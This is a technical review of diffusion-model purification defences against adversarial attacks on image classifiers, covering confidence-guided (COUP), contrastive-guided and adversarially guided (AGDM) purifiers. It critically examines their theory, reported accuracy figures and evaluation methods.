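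The guidance strength λ is meant to reflect how much the defender trusts the classifier. Zhang and colleagues found that robust accuracy was highest at λ = 1. By Bayes' rule, this setting makes the score equal to that of a diffusion model for the leading class alone. In the toy example, for instance, +0.30 is exactly the score of the upper bell curve. Zhang and colleagues also varied λ from 0 to 10 on the toy data and added errors to the classifier. Guidance reduced label flips when the errors were small or absent, but when they were large, the classifier was an unreliable guide and λ had to be chosen more carefully.

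COUP applies an ordinary classifier, trained on clean images, to each intermediate image, whereas Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on noised images. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid the mismatch between clean training images and noisy inputs by skipping the initial noising and starting the reverse process from the attacked image itself, at t* = 0.1. The classifier's first input therefore contains no added noise. Each reverse step then adds a little, with a standard deviation of about 0.046 at the start on the −1 to 1 scale, and the diffusion model removes noise as it goes. They don't report how accurate the classifier is on these intermediate images.

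They omit the noising because they think it causes semantic drift. In one of their examples, DiffPure turned a frog into a bird. The reverse process alone avoided such changes but smoothed away detail, including an aeroplane's wing. This is probably because the diffusion model is trained on noised images, so it may remove real texture as if it were noise when none has been added. Skipping the noising may therefore cause part of the information loss that COUP repairs.

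The guidance term is small. At λ = 1, the weights β(t)dt on its gradient add up to only about 0.11 over the whole run, and Zhang and colleagues had to turn off reduced-precision arithmetic because rounding could affect the term. On one graphics card, COUP took 7.7 seconds to purify a CIFAR-10 image, and DiffPure took 5.8.

### Fourteen failures

The main evidence for the diagnosis is a case study of 14 attacked images. Zhang and colleagues turned off COUP's guidance and attacked it using APGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) with the cross-entropy loss. They kept images that the purifier failed on. Then they removed the random noise from the reverse process and plotted the classifier's average confidence in the true label and in the adversarial label as purification went on.

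Without guidance, confidence in the true label fell during purification while confidence in the adversarial label rose. After 90 steps, confidence in the true label suddenly fell very low and the adversarial label dominated. If the run had 100 steps, as t* = 0.1 suggests, this drop came in the last ten. Zhang and colleagues call this "over purification". With guidance, confidence in the true label rose rapidly at the very start, and the purified images were classified correctly.

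These curves show that guidance can reverse failures of the unguided purifier. But the sample contains only images on which the unguided purifier failed, so it leaves out any that the unguided purifier got right and COUP got wrong. The pictures in the appendix are an even more favourable selection, because they show failures that guidance corrected.

Another problem is that APGD had fitted the perturbations to the unguided purifier, and almost any change to a purifier can spoil a perturbation made for the old version. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a well-known study of broken defences, an adaptive attack on a modified defence has to take the modification into account. The 14 images would be much better evidence if APGD had attacked the guided purifier and still failed on them.

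The classifier's confidence is also a poor measure of how much information the image has kept, because the guidance directly raises it. The classifier can become more confident in "frog" without the image gaining any visible feature of a frog. A second classifier, not used for guidance, would give a more independent measure.

Removing the random noise from the reverse process also requires halving the score term, because half of it normally offsets the fresh noise that each step adds. Zhang and colleagues do not mention this standard adjustment. If they kept the full score, their process removed noise at twice the appropriate rate, which could by itself cause much of the late collapse. The ordinary random process might lose less information.

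### Accuracy on the benchmarks

In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. They took DiffPure as the unguided baseline:

| Attack and cap on δ | DiffPure, standard | COUP, standard | DiffPure, robust | COUP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 per colour value | 89.02% | 90.04% | 70.64% | 73.05% |
| AutoAttack, overall length 0.5 | 91.03% | 92.58% | 78.58% | 83.13% |
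| BPDA with EOT, 8/255 per colour value | 89.02% | 90.04% | 81.40% | 83.20% |

The gains in robust accuracy are about 12, 23 and 9 images. The 23-image gain, under the limit on the perturbation's overall length, is the most persuasive. For AutoAttack, they ran both the standard set of attacks and the set meant for randomised defences, and reported the lower accuracy. One such evaluation took about 18 days on two graphics cards, so they give no error bars.

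GDMP, which guides by distance, had 76.22% robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT, seven points below COUP. Unguided DiffPure also beat GDMP in that test, so the gap doesn't show that confidence is a better guide than distance.

Unlike DiffPure, COUP adds guidance and omits the initial noising. In an ablation under APGD with perturbations capped at 8/255, the reverse process alone was more robust than DiffPure, and adding confidence guidance improved robustness further, with both WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. Guidance therefore doesn't explain all of COUP's gain over DiffPure in the main table, although Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to it.

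On CIFAR-100, they also added the guidance to a different diffusion purifier, one that maximises an image's likelihood. Robust accuracy under APGD was 40.55% with guidance and 38.67% without. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable comparison, with 40.62% for COUP and 42.19% for DiffPure under AutoAttack. The underlying purifiers may differ, so this result doesn't show that guidance did harm, but it gives little reason to expect a gain on a dataset with more classes.

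Two smaller tests used an adversarially trained classifier and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. With the adversarially trained classifier, COUP raised robust accuracy under APGD from 70.90% to 77.15%. Against the noise, accuracy on 500 images was 87.8% without purification, 92.6% with the reverse process alone and 93.0% with COUP, so guidance added only two correct images. The noise was not fitted to the classifier, so the classifier was a fairly reliable guide, and there was little left for it to correct.

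### When the wrong class leads

Confidence guidance is circular on an attacked image, because the attacker chose δ to make the classifier predict a wrong class, and the defender then uses the same classifier to decide which class to strengthen. Lin and colleagues raise this objection to COUP, arguing that an ordinary classifier under attack may give incorrect gradients and steer the image towards the wrong label.

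A two-class example shows both effects. Let p be the classifier's confidence in the true class. An image's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are positive when the true class leads. Suppose each guidance step raises the leading class's log-odds by half the trailing class's probability.

If the true class starts with a confidence of 0.6, the first step raises its log-odds from 0.41 to 0.61 and its confidence to 0.65. After three steps, its confidence is 0.72. If the true class starts at 0.4, the wrong class leads at 0.6 and guidance raises its confidence by the same amounts, so after three steps confidence in the true class is 0.28.

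Denoising moves the image at the same time, and it may work for or against the true class. Suppose that it changes the log-odds by 0.15 per step. In the first row below, it causes drift and lowers confidence in the true class. In the second, it removes δ and raises that confidence:

| True class at the start | Effect of denoising | After three steps, unguided | After three steps, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
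| 0.60 | Lowers it | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | Raises it | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Guidance keeps the label from flipping to the wrong class in the first case, but it also keeps the true label from being recovered in the second. If the steps continue, the true class's probability under guidance approaches 0.70 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, where it never overtakes the wrong class. Guidance makes the current label harder to change, whether it is right or wrong. It should therefore help when the true class already leads, perhaps because noising has hidden δ, and do harm when the wrong class still leads.

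In the harmful case, the guidance preserves δ and also adds a new perturbation that helps the attacker, because it follows the gradient of the confidence in a wrong class, as a targeted attack does. The cap of 8/255 doesn't limit this new perturbation.

When the guidance does harm depends on the attack. An ordinary PGD perturbation can make the undefended classifier almost certain of the wrong class. The guidance is then close to zero, so denoising can begin to remove δ without interference. As the classifier becomes less confident in the wrong class, the guidance grows, and it counteracts the denoising most strongly just before the true class would become the most likely.

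*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021), an earlier defence without a diffusion model, has the same circularity. It adds a layer that changes each input before classification to increase the classifier's confidence in its predicted label. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) argues that raising confidence in a prediction doesn't change the prediction, so the layer cannot make the classifier fundamentally more robust. Under an attack that ignored confidence scores, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the layer. This argument doesn't strictly apply to COUP, because denoising can still change the leading class between guidance steps. But the improvement then depends on how denoising and guidance interact, since guidance alone only reinforces the existing prediction.

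### The case for trusting the classifier

Because the true label is unknown, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing it with the label of a nearby image that is more probable under the data distribution. They use the image being purified as that nearby image. They argue that a classifier is more reliable where training images are dense. In an appendix, they estimate class probabilities by counting random training examples near a point on the boundary, and show that the estimate varies less when the point lies in a denser region. Denoising moves the image towards such regions, so the classifier's choice should become more reliable.

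The counting argument deals with chance errors from limited training data. An attacker searches for errors, so a region's average reliability is weak evidence that the classifier is right about the particular image the attacker finds there. COUP also applies guidance from the first step, when the image is still the attacked one and, by Zhang and colleagues' own reasoning, the classifier is least reliable.

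Their curves don't support this account either. Confidence in the true label rose under guidance at the very beginning, before denoising could have moved the images far. Guidance raises only the leading class, so the true class was probably already leading on many of the 14 images when purification started. This is plausible because APGD had fitted δ to the output of the unguided purifier, so δ didn't have to fool the classifier on the unpurified image. The case study seems to show guidance protecting a true class that already led, as in the example that starts at 0.6. It provides little evidence about images on which the attack makes the wrong class lead from the start.

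Their theoretical result has the same restriction. They prove that when a one-dimensional process starts on the correct side of the boundary, an additional force away from the boundary, supplied by the true classifier, makes crossing less likely. In their toy data, an attacker who moved the starting point from 0.2 to −0.2 would reverse every sign. The score would then pull the point back towards its true class, and the stronger guidance would drive it further away.

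### The attacker's path through the guidance

The guidance also gives an adaptive attacker another way to influence the result. DiffPure applies the classifier only to the finished image, but COUP also uses it to shape the image at every step. An attacker can therefore choose δ to mislead COUP's guidance as well as the final decision. Finding such a δ requires second derivatives, because the attacker has to differentiate the guidance term, which is already a gradient of the classifier.

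Zhang and colleagues' formula for the attack gradient includes the second derivative of the log confidence, so the AutoAttack and APGD tests differentiate through the guidance in principle. The simple form of BPDA does not differentiate through it, because it skips the purifier.

It is doubtful that the attack uses this path well. Zhang and colleagues compute the gradients by the adjoint method, which overstated DiffPure's robust accuracy by more than 27 points in Lee and Kim's tests. COUP's lead over DiffPure is 2.4 points, much smaller than that error. Lin and colleagues compare several purifiers under Lee and Kim's attack but report no result for COUP.

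High confidence can hinder the attacker too. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* explains that maximising confidence flattens the cross-entropy loss, which causes numerical problems for PGD and for attacks that only query the classifier's scores. COUP's ablations use APGD with that loss. Its main results may be less affected, because the full AutoAttack also includes attacks whose losses depend less on the scale of the scores.

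A stronger evaluation would use EOT and attack a shortened copy of the purification process that keeps the guidance and its second derivatives. It could also add a term to the attacker's loss that rewards making the classifier favor a wrong class in the early steps. The tester could start the search from ordinary PGD perturbations, which already make the undefended classifier favor a wrong class.

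### Following the leading class

A defender can test the circularity objection by purifying attacked images with known labels, both with and without guidance, and recording the classifier's leading class at every reverse step. Both runs should start from the same image and use the same random noise. If the true class leads when guidance begins and loses the lead only in the unguided run, guidance has prevented a flip. If the wrong class leads at first and the true class recovers only in the unguided run, guidance has blocked the recovery.

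A defender could also decide when to turn guidance on by finding the step at which the true class usually becomes the top prediction. If denoising tends to restore the true class by step 40, counting down from 100, the defender could leave guidance off until then. This may lose some images that were classified correctly at the start but drifted away from the true class early. A second classifier should be used to track the same images, because guidance raises the guiding classifier's confidence whether or not the content improves.

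Final accuracy gives only the difference between flips repaired and flips caused. COUP's gain of about 12 images over DiffPure could mean that it repaired 12 and caused none, or that it repaired 60 and caused 48. The first result would be convincing evidence of improvement, but the second could easily be chance. The tester should therefore attack the guided and unguided purifiers separately, then count repaired and caused flips for unattacked images and for each attack. Running the unguided purifier twice with different noise shows how many labels change in each direction without guidance.

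## Contrastive guidance

Contrastive guidance compares the images in a batch and adjusts each one to make it more distinct from the others, on the assumption that distinct images are easier to classify. Unlike COUP, which strengthens whichever class the classifier currently prefers, it doesn't use a class. In *Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) report gains of up to 27 points in robust accuracy over unguided DiffPure, but only under some attacks.

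### The contrastive loss

A contrastive loss scores one image, the anchor, by comparing it with others. Its positive pair is an image that it should resemble, often a cropped or recoloured copy of the anchor. Its negative pairs are images that it should differ from, usually the rest of the batch. A neural network called an encoder, F, turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. The similarity of images u and v is then

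g(u, v) = exp(F(u) · F(v) / τ)

The dot product F(u) · F(v) is large when the two lists of features point in the same direction, and τ is a setting called the temperature. For an anchor a with positive pair p, the InfoNCE loss is

ℓ = −log( g(a, p) / Σ g(a, k) )

where the sum runs over the other images k in the batch. The loss falls when the anchor's features move towards those of the positive pair or away from those of the negatives.

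Suppose the anchor's dot product is 0.9 with its positive pair, and 0.5 and 0.1 with two negatives. If the sum in the denominator includes the positive pair, as it usually does, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.61 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.1. The gradient pushes the anchor away from a weighted average of the negatives, and the temperature also sets these weights. The closer negative has 69% of the weight at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% at 0.1.

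Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, had already used this loss to guide a diffusion model, but to generate extra training images for classifiers. In their toy data, the versions of the loss without class labels spread each class into a ring, and only a version with labels separated the classes. On real images, the guidance sometimes changed what an image showed. This does little harm to training data, because Ouyang and colleagues labelled the images after generating them, but in a purifier it would flip the label. Even as training data, the guided images had little benefit, changing the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on them by between −0.1 and +0.7 points.

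### Guiding a batch of images

Bai and colleagues start with a batch of m received images and add noise to each, up to the same levels as DiffPure. At every reverse step, each image in turn serves as the anchor. Its positive pair is its own state at the previous reverse step, and its negatives are the other images at the current step. The defender computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the anchor and adds it to the diffusion network's output:

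ε̃(x_t) = ε_θ(x_t) + λ · ∇ℓ

The guidance strength is λ. A numerical solver then uses ε̃ to take the next reverse step, and the diffusion model needs no retraining. The first reverse step has no earlier state to use, and Bai and colleagues don't specify a substitute.

The choice of positive pair affects whether guidance restores the adversarial perturbation δ. The pair consists of two consecutive states, which differ by one small step, so it pulls the features toward their previous values. If δ has already distorted those features, this pull helps preserve the distortion, even though no term compares the pixels with the received image. The pull also never weakens, because the previous state isn't in the current batch and the printed sum therefore leaves out the positive pair. In the usual formula, the sum includes that pair, and the pull fades once the pair dominates the sum.

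They also use a variant that concentrates on hard negatives, the images whose features are closest to the anchor's. Some of these belong to the anchor's own class and shouldn't count as negatives. With π for the chance that a random image shares the anchor's class, the loss is

ℓ = −log( g(a, p) / (g(a, p) + m · h / (1 − π)) )

where h is the average similarity to the other images, weighted towards the closest ones, minus π times the estimated average similarity to images of the same class. This corrects for images of the same class on average, but without labels it cannot identify them. On CIFAR-10, Ouyang and colleagues set π to 0.1, the share of each class.

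Bai and colleagues give no values for the temperature, the batch size or λ. Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 512 on CIFAR-10, with λ = 20,000 and a temperature of 0.1 for InfoNCE, and λ = 100,000 and a temperature of 10 for the hard-negative loss.

The plus sign in front of λ is correct only if ε_θ estimates the noise. A reverse step subtracts the estimated noise, so adding the gradient to the estimate moves the image against the gradient and lowers the loss. Ouyang and colleagues use it this way. Bai and colleagues keep the plus sign but call ε_θ the score, and they put ε̃ where the score belongs in their reverse equation. A reverse step moves the image along the score, so adding the gradient raises the loss. If implemented as written, their method would push each image away from its own earlier state and towards the rest of the batch.

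The paper's theory uses the opposite sign, which is correct for a score, so the error may be only in the printed algorithm. The released code would show which sign the experiments used. Anyone who implements the method can check the sign by applying the guidance term alone, without sampling noise; if the sign is correct, the loss should fall.

### A theory with two classes

The theoretical argument uses artificial data in d dimensions:

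x = yμ + ξ

The label y is +1 or −1, μ is a fixed vector that points from one class towards the other, and ξ is Gaussian noise. The classifier averages n training examples, each multiplied by its label, which gives

θ = μ + (1/n) Σ y_i ξ_i

It predicts the sign of ⟨x, θ⟩, the dot product of x and θ. The classifier has therefore learned the class direction μ plus some leftover noise from its training set. The modelled attack exploits the leftover noise:

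δ = −32n · (‖μ‖² / d) · y · Σ y_i ξ_i

Bai and colleagues prove that this attack flips the predicted label with high probability. But in high dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so δ hardly changes ⟨x, μ⟩. The attacked sample stays on the correct side along μ, and a classifier that used only μ would still label it correctly. This favours any purifier that strengthens the signal along μ, although an attacker who knew about such a purifier could aim δ along μ instead.

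Bai and colleagues' main theorem, Theorem 3.4, concerns the unguided purifier. It assumes that the noise level is not too high relative to the strength of the class signal, and that this signal is strong relative to the number of training examples but weak relative to the noise in the data. Under these conditions, the theorem gives an upper bound on y⟨x(0), μ⟩ that holds with high probability, where x(0) is the purified sample. Bai and colleagues interpret this as showing that purification can recover the correct sign. That would require a lower bound showing that y⟨x(0), μ⟩ is greater than zero, whereas a purified sample with a value of −100 would also satisfy the theorem's upper bound.

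Their appendix comes closer to the result they need. It shows that y⟨x, μ⟩ is positive when the reverse process starts, with a margin of at least five times the random part. Each reverse step then adds a term with the same sign as the current value, so the value should grow. But the last lines of the proof bound the sum of these terms from above and leave out the positive starting value, so even the printed upper bound doesn't follow. A repaired proof would need to keep the starting value, bound the sum from below, and control the random part over the whole run.

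Even then, the theorem would show only that purification preserves a sign that the attack never changed. The classifier erred because of the leftover noise in θ, and the theorem doesn't cover the purified sample's component in that direction. The theory's reverse equation also combines half the score with the full random noise, which requires the full score. The reverse process therefore has no drift perpendicular to μ and removes none of δ there. In this model, guidance can correct the label only by increasing the class signal until it outweighs what remains of δ.

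The assumptions are also far from real images. For the attack and the theorem both to hold with 95% confidence, the conditions require at least 70 training examples and about 100 million dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Results like this often hold well outside their formal conditions, so the mismatch alone doesn't make the intuition wrong.

### Which way the guidance pushes

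No theorem covers the guidance itself. Bai and colleagues calculate its direction for an encoder F(x) = ⟨x, μ⟩, using the sample as its own positive pair. At a temperature of 1, the guidance is

2⟨x, μ⟩μ − Mμ

where M is a weighted average of ⟨x_j, μ⟩ over the batch. The weights are proportional to exp(⟨x, μ⟩⟨x_j, μ⟩), so they favour samples on the same side as the anchor.

Bai and colleagues describe the positive-pair term 2⟨x, μ⟩μ as pointing towards the true class, but it does so only if the sample is already on that side. If the true label is +1, a sample with ⟨x, μ⟩ = 2 gets a push of +4μ towards its true class, but a sample with ⟨x, μ⟩ = −1 gets a push of −2μ, further into the wrong class. Confidence guidance likewise pushes a sample towards its true class only if the sample is already on that side.

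They also argue that the negatives push in the same direction as the positive pair, because they assume that every negative belongs to the other class. A real batch contains images of the anchor's class too. In the table below, the true label is again +1, each batch has two other samples, and a positive push is towards the true class:

| Anchor's ⟨x, μ⟩ | Other samples | Push from positive pair | Push from negatives | Total |
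|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 and −2 | +4 | +2.0 | +6.0 |
| 2 | 2 and −2 | +4 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 | 5 and −2 | +4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |
| −1 | −2 and −2 | −2 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| −1 | 2 and −2 | −2 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| −1 | 2 and 2 | −2 | −2.0 | −4.0 |

Only the first row matches the case Bai and colleagues describe. In the third row, the anchor starts on the correct side, but another sample of the same class has a stronger class signal, and the guidance pushes the anchor towards the wrong class. In the actual algorithm, the positive pair is the previous state. If the defender treats that state as fixed, the factor of 2 disappears, which halves the push from the positive pair and gives the negatives even more influence.

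With ten equally common classes, a random batch of eight images has about a 48% chance of containing no other image of the anchor's class. In a batch of 64, the chance is about 0.1%.

The encoder in the theory already has the class direction μ built in, so a defender who had such an encoder could classify with it and ignore this attack. For the experiments, Bai and colleagues trained a feature extractor on the training set as the encoder, but they do not state its architecture. Ouyang and colleagues earlier used features from a pretrained WideResNet-28-10, sometimes followed by a small extra network. If the purifier does the same, its encoder closely resembles the classifier under attack, and a δ that misleads one may well mislead the other.

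### Results with and without the purifier's gradients

Bai and colleagues compared their method with DiffPure on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The AutoAttack tests gave the attacker gradients through the purifier, while BPDA skips it. The classifiers were a WideResNet-28-10 for the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 for GTSRB:

| Dataset | Attack and cap on δ | DiffPure, standard | Contrastive, standard | DiffPure, robust | Contrastive, robust |
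|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 89.02% | 91.41% | 70.64% | 82.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, length 0.5 | 91.03% | 93.75% | 78.58% | 84.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | BPDA with EOT, 8/255 | 89.02% | 92.61% | 81.40% | 81.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 62.50% | 57.82% | 8.60% | 24.22% |
| GTSRB | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 77.35% | 78.91% | 42.19% | 69.53% |
| GTSRB | AutoAttack, length 0.5 | 87.50% | 84.37% | 59.38% | 71.35% |
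| GTSRB | BPDA with EOT, 8/255 | 80.00% | 80.00% | 61.43% | 61.25% |

Robust accuracy improves by 6 to 27 points under AutoAttack but hardly at all under BPDA. One would expect this pattern if guidance mainly made the purifier's gradients harder to follow.

The samples were also small. Bai and colleagues used random subsets of unstated size to save computation. For the two WideResNets on CIFAR-10, the subset probably had 128 images, because all eight accuracies under AutoAttack correspond to whole numbers of images out of 128. The 12-point gain in the first row would then be about 16 images, which is still hard to attribute to chance. But standard accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, yet on GTSRB it ranges from 77.35% to 87.50% for the same unguided purifier. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the guided purifier's standard accuracy is 96.36% in the main results and 88.35% in the appendix at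 the same noise level.

CIFAR-100 provides the most direct test of adding the guidance. There, guidance raised robust accuracy from DiffPure's 8.60% to 24.22% and lowered standard accuracy by almost five points. However, both robust accuracies are well below the 42.19% that Lin and colleagues list for DiffPure under AutoAttack on the same dataset.

In further tests, the attacker had no access to the purifier's gradients. Bai and colleagues included GDMP, which guides by pixel distance, in some of them:

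| Dataset and classifier | Attack | DiffPure | GDMP | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | 77.86% | 77.80% | 77.08% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD with EOT | 84.44% | 86.00% | 84.83% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD with EOT | 34.64% | 34.90% | 34.70% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD with EOT | 42.58% | 42.58% | 41.70% |
| ImageNet, transformer | PGD with EOT | 55.57% | 55.27% | 55.47% |

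The cap on the perturbation was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. Contrastive guidance brought no clear gain in any of these tests. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, its average standard accuracy matched DiffPure's to two decimal places. Either the guidance was too weak to change how many images were classified correctly, or Bai and colleagues measured standard accuracy once and used the result for both methods.

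Under AutoAttack with the 8/255 cap on the WideResNet-28-10, the contrastive purifier had 82.81% robust accuracy when the attacker had its gradients and 77.08% when the attacker didn't. Extra information shouldn't weaken an attack, since the attacker can ignore it. DiffPure shows the expected order, with 70.64% when the attacker had gradients and 77.86% otherwise. The reversal occurred in four of the six AutoAttack settings on CIFAR-10 that Bai and colleagues tested with and without gradients. Small samples may explain part of the reversal, but it is a standard warning sign of misleading gradients.

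The result of their PGD attack on DiffPure supports the same conclusion. The attack had access to the purifier's gradients but left robust accuracy at 81.70%, while Lee and Kim reduced it to 46.84% on the same kind of purifier.

A better attack removes most of the contrastive method's advantage over DiffPure. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which proposes a different purifier, reports 49.22% for the contrastive method on the WideResNet-28-10 under PGD with EOT and the 8/255 cap. Because the method is so slow, that attack ran for 100 iterations, half as many as for the other purifiers. DiffPure's 46.84% came from 200 iterations, so the 2.4-point gap might vanish under equal attacks. On the larger WideResNet-70-16, the contrastive method had 48.83%, below DiffPure's 51.13% even with the shorter attack.

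The method did better when the attack limited the overall length of δ to 0.5. It kept 86.13% on the smaller network, compared with 79.45% for DiffPure, though again under half the iterations.

Later comparisons can mislead readers about the method. *Divide and Conquer* and Pei and colleagues both list 77.08% for it under AutoAttack, but that result comes from an attack that did not use the purifier's gradients. *Divide and Conquer* also lists 41.7% on ImageNet, under a heading that gives the cap as 8/255. That figure matches the result Bai and colleagues obtained at 4/255, also without those gradients.

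When Bai and colleagues removed the random noise from the reverse process, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell whether or not the attack had access to gradients, from 82.81% to 69.79% with access and from 77.08% to 68.36% without it. The noise therefore seems to help remove δ as well as hinder the attacker's search. DiffPure lost about ten points from the same change without gradient access, so the effect does not depend on the contrastive loss.

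### Purifying one image at a time

When a service processes several users' requests in one batch, the negatives for each image include other people's images. The same photograph could therefore get different labels in different batches, even with identical random noise. Bai and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

An attacker may be able to exploit this dependence on the other images in the batch. In the toy calculation, replacing two companions at −2 with two at 2 changes the total push on a sample at −1 from 0 to −4. The cap on δ limits changes to the attacked image but not the choice of companions. Someone who can submit several images to the same batch could choose them to steer the purification of one image, possibly one from another user.

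An image's companions in the batch also complicate robustness tests. If the tester regroups the images after computing δ, each perturbation is tested with companions it wasn't computed for, and robust accuracy may rise for that reason alone. A careful tester would average the attack's gradients over random companions, as EOT does over random noise.

A service that receives images one at a time can't use the method as described. A batch of one has no negatives, so the sum in the InfoNCE loss is empty and the loss is undefined. The service could wait until enough requests arrive, but that causes delays and lets users affect one another's results. Filling the batch with copies of the image would be worse, because the guidance would push the image away from its own content.

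A fixed bank of stored images is more practical. Ouyang and colleagues list real images among the possible negatives. The service could purify its bank once and store the features at every reverse step. Storing the 640 features of a WideResNet-28-10 for each of 512 images at each of 100 steps would take about 33 million numbers, which fit easily in memory. Each result would then depend only on the received image, the random noise and a bank that the defender controls.

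The bank still needs images from every class, including the input's own, so the guidance also pushes the input away from images of its own class. Leaving those images out would require knowing the label the service is trying to find. Before relying on such a purifier, a tester should purify the same images with several different banks, keeping the random noise the same, and count the labels that change. Repeating the test with one bank and different noise shows whether changing the bank alters more labels than changing the noise does.

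## Matching the input through an adversarially trained network

Contrastive guidance depends on an encoder, so an attacker who misleads the encoder also misleads the guidance. Lin, Tao and colleagues, who raised the circularity objection to COUP, see the same weakness in guided purifiers generally. Earlier methods compute their guidance from the attacked image, using a distance or an unprotected network, so the guidance may preserve the adversarial perturbation δ or even strengthen it. Their purifier, AGDM (adversarial guided diffusion model), still pulls the image being purified towards the received one, but it compares the two through an auxiliary network trained on attacked images. Wu and colleagues had rejected a distance between network features in 2022 because an attacker could target the network, and adversarial training is meant to address that concern.

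### Comparing network outputs

AGDM conditions each reverse step on the received image x_adv and on a class label y. Lin and colleagues assume that these two are independent once x_t is known, which gives

p(x_t | x_{t+1}, y, x_adv) = Z · p(x_t | x_{t+1}) · p(y | x_t) · p(x_adv | x_t)

where Z is a constant. The assumption can't be strictly true. After noising, the received image still holds information about the label that x_t has lost, which is the reason for matching it at all. But the assumption splits the guidance into two terms that a single network f can supply.

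The network's class probabilities provide p(y | x_t). For the other term, AGDM uses the exponential form that Wang and colleagues assumed for pixel distance, with network outputs in place of pixels:

p(x_adv | x_t) ∝ exp(−D(f(x_adv), f(x_t)))

Taking logarithms and gradients, and multiplying both guidance terms by the strength s, turns the score into

∇ log p(x_t) + s · ∇ log p(y | x_t) − s · ∇D(f(x_adv), f(x_t))

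and the reverse step into

x_{t−1} ~ N(μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | x_t) − s · Σ · ∇D(f(x_adv), f(x_t)), Σ)

As in GDMP, the defender starts from the noised input and shifts the mean at every step, but here the shift uses two gradients computed through f. Lin and colleagues set s = 1. The printed algorithm compares x_t with the received image without adding noise to that image, so f must give similar outputs for an image with and without noise. Otherwise, part of the distance only measures the noise.

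The algorithm's only listed input is the attacked image, so the label y must be predicted. If f predicts it from the attacked image, the class term resembles COUP's guidance with a more robust classifier. When reproducing AGDM, it is worth checking that the test code never passes the true label to this term, since that would reveal the correct class to the purifier.

To see how f changes the pull towards δ, take D to be the squared difference and treat f as roughly linear, so that f(u) ≈ Ju for a matrix J. Then

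∇D = 2JᵀJ · (x_t − x − δ)

With pixel distance, J leaves the image unchanged, so guidance weights x and δ equally. With a network, guidance weights each pattern by the square of f's response to it. If f responds to δ a tenth as strongly as to the content that defines the class, guidance restores δ a hundredth as fast as that content. An ordinary classifier would do worse than pixel distance. The attacker chose δ because classifiers respond to it far more strongly than its size warrants, so guidance through an ordinary classifier could restore δ faster than it restores the content.

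This calculation gives a reason to train f adversarially, but the benefit is limited because adversarial training reduces the response to δ without removing it.

### Training the auxiliary network

The training loss for f has a term for accuracy and a term for stability:

L = CE(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x_adv))

The cross-entropy CE is small when the network gives a clean training image its correct label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is small when the network's outputs for the clean image and its attacked copy agree. The loss has the same form as TRADES, a widely used adversarial training method from 2019, and Lin and colleagues take their weight λ = 6 from that line of work. The KL term suits AGDM because the guidance relies on f(x_adv) being a good substitute for f(x), which the defender never has.

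Neither term involves the diffusion model, which is why AGDM's training takes less computation. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) instead fine-tunes the purifier. Its loss adds the generative model's usual training loss, computed on attacked images, to the cross-entropy of the classifier's output after purification, so each update must run the purifier and backpropagate through it. With a diffusion purifier of 100 reverse steps and an attack of ten PGD iterations on each training batch, this would mean about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the diffusion network. AGDM's training would need about ten forward and ten backward passes through f, and it leaves the pretrained diffusion model unchanged.

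Lin and colleagues also argue that training a generative model on attacked images lowers its accuracy on clean ones, so they compute their accuracy term on clean images only. *ADBM* instead trains on attacked images, building a new reverse process that leads from their noised versions back to the clean originals.

The saving applies only to training. Purification remains slow, and a single attack on 512 images took about 13.8 hours on a machine with four graphics cards.

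### Three kinds of guidance under PGD with EOT

For their most demanding CIFAR-10 test, Lin and colleagues followed Lee and Kim's procedure of PGD with EOT. They used the WideResNet-28-10 classifier, the 8/255 cap and noise level 100, and set their result beside Lee and Kim's figures for other purifiers:

| Purifier | Guidance | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDMP | Pixel distance | 93.50% | 24.06% |
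| DiffPure | None | 90.07% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | None | 90.16% | 55.82% |
| AGDM | Adversarially trained network | 90.42% | 64.06% |

The stated gain of 17.22 points is AGDM's lead over DiffPure. That is about 88 of the 512 test images, far too many to be due to chance. AGDM leads the best unguided purifier in the table by 8.24 points, or about 42 images.

Lin and colleagues use the same subtraction to conclude that ordinary guidance raises standard accuracy by 3.43 points and lowers robust accuracy by 22.78 points. However, GDMP also uses more runs and a lower noise level than DiffPure. When Lee and Kim changed only the guidance, robust accuracy fell by 14.4 points. The 93.50% standard accuracy used for GDMP comes from its original paper. Lee and Kim's figure of 89.96% would erase the claimed gain.

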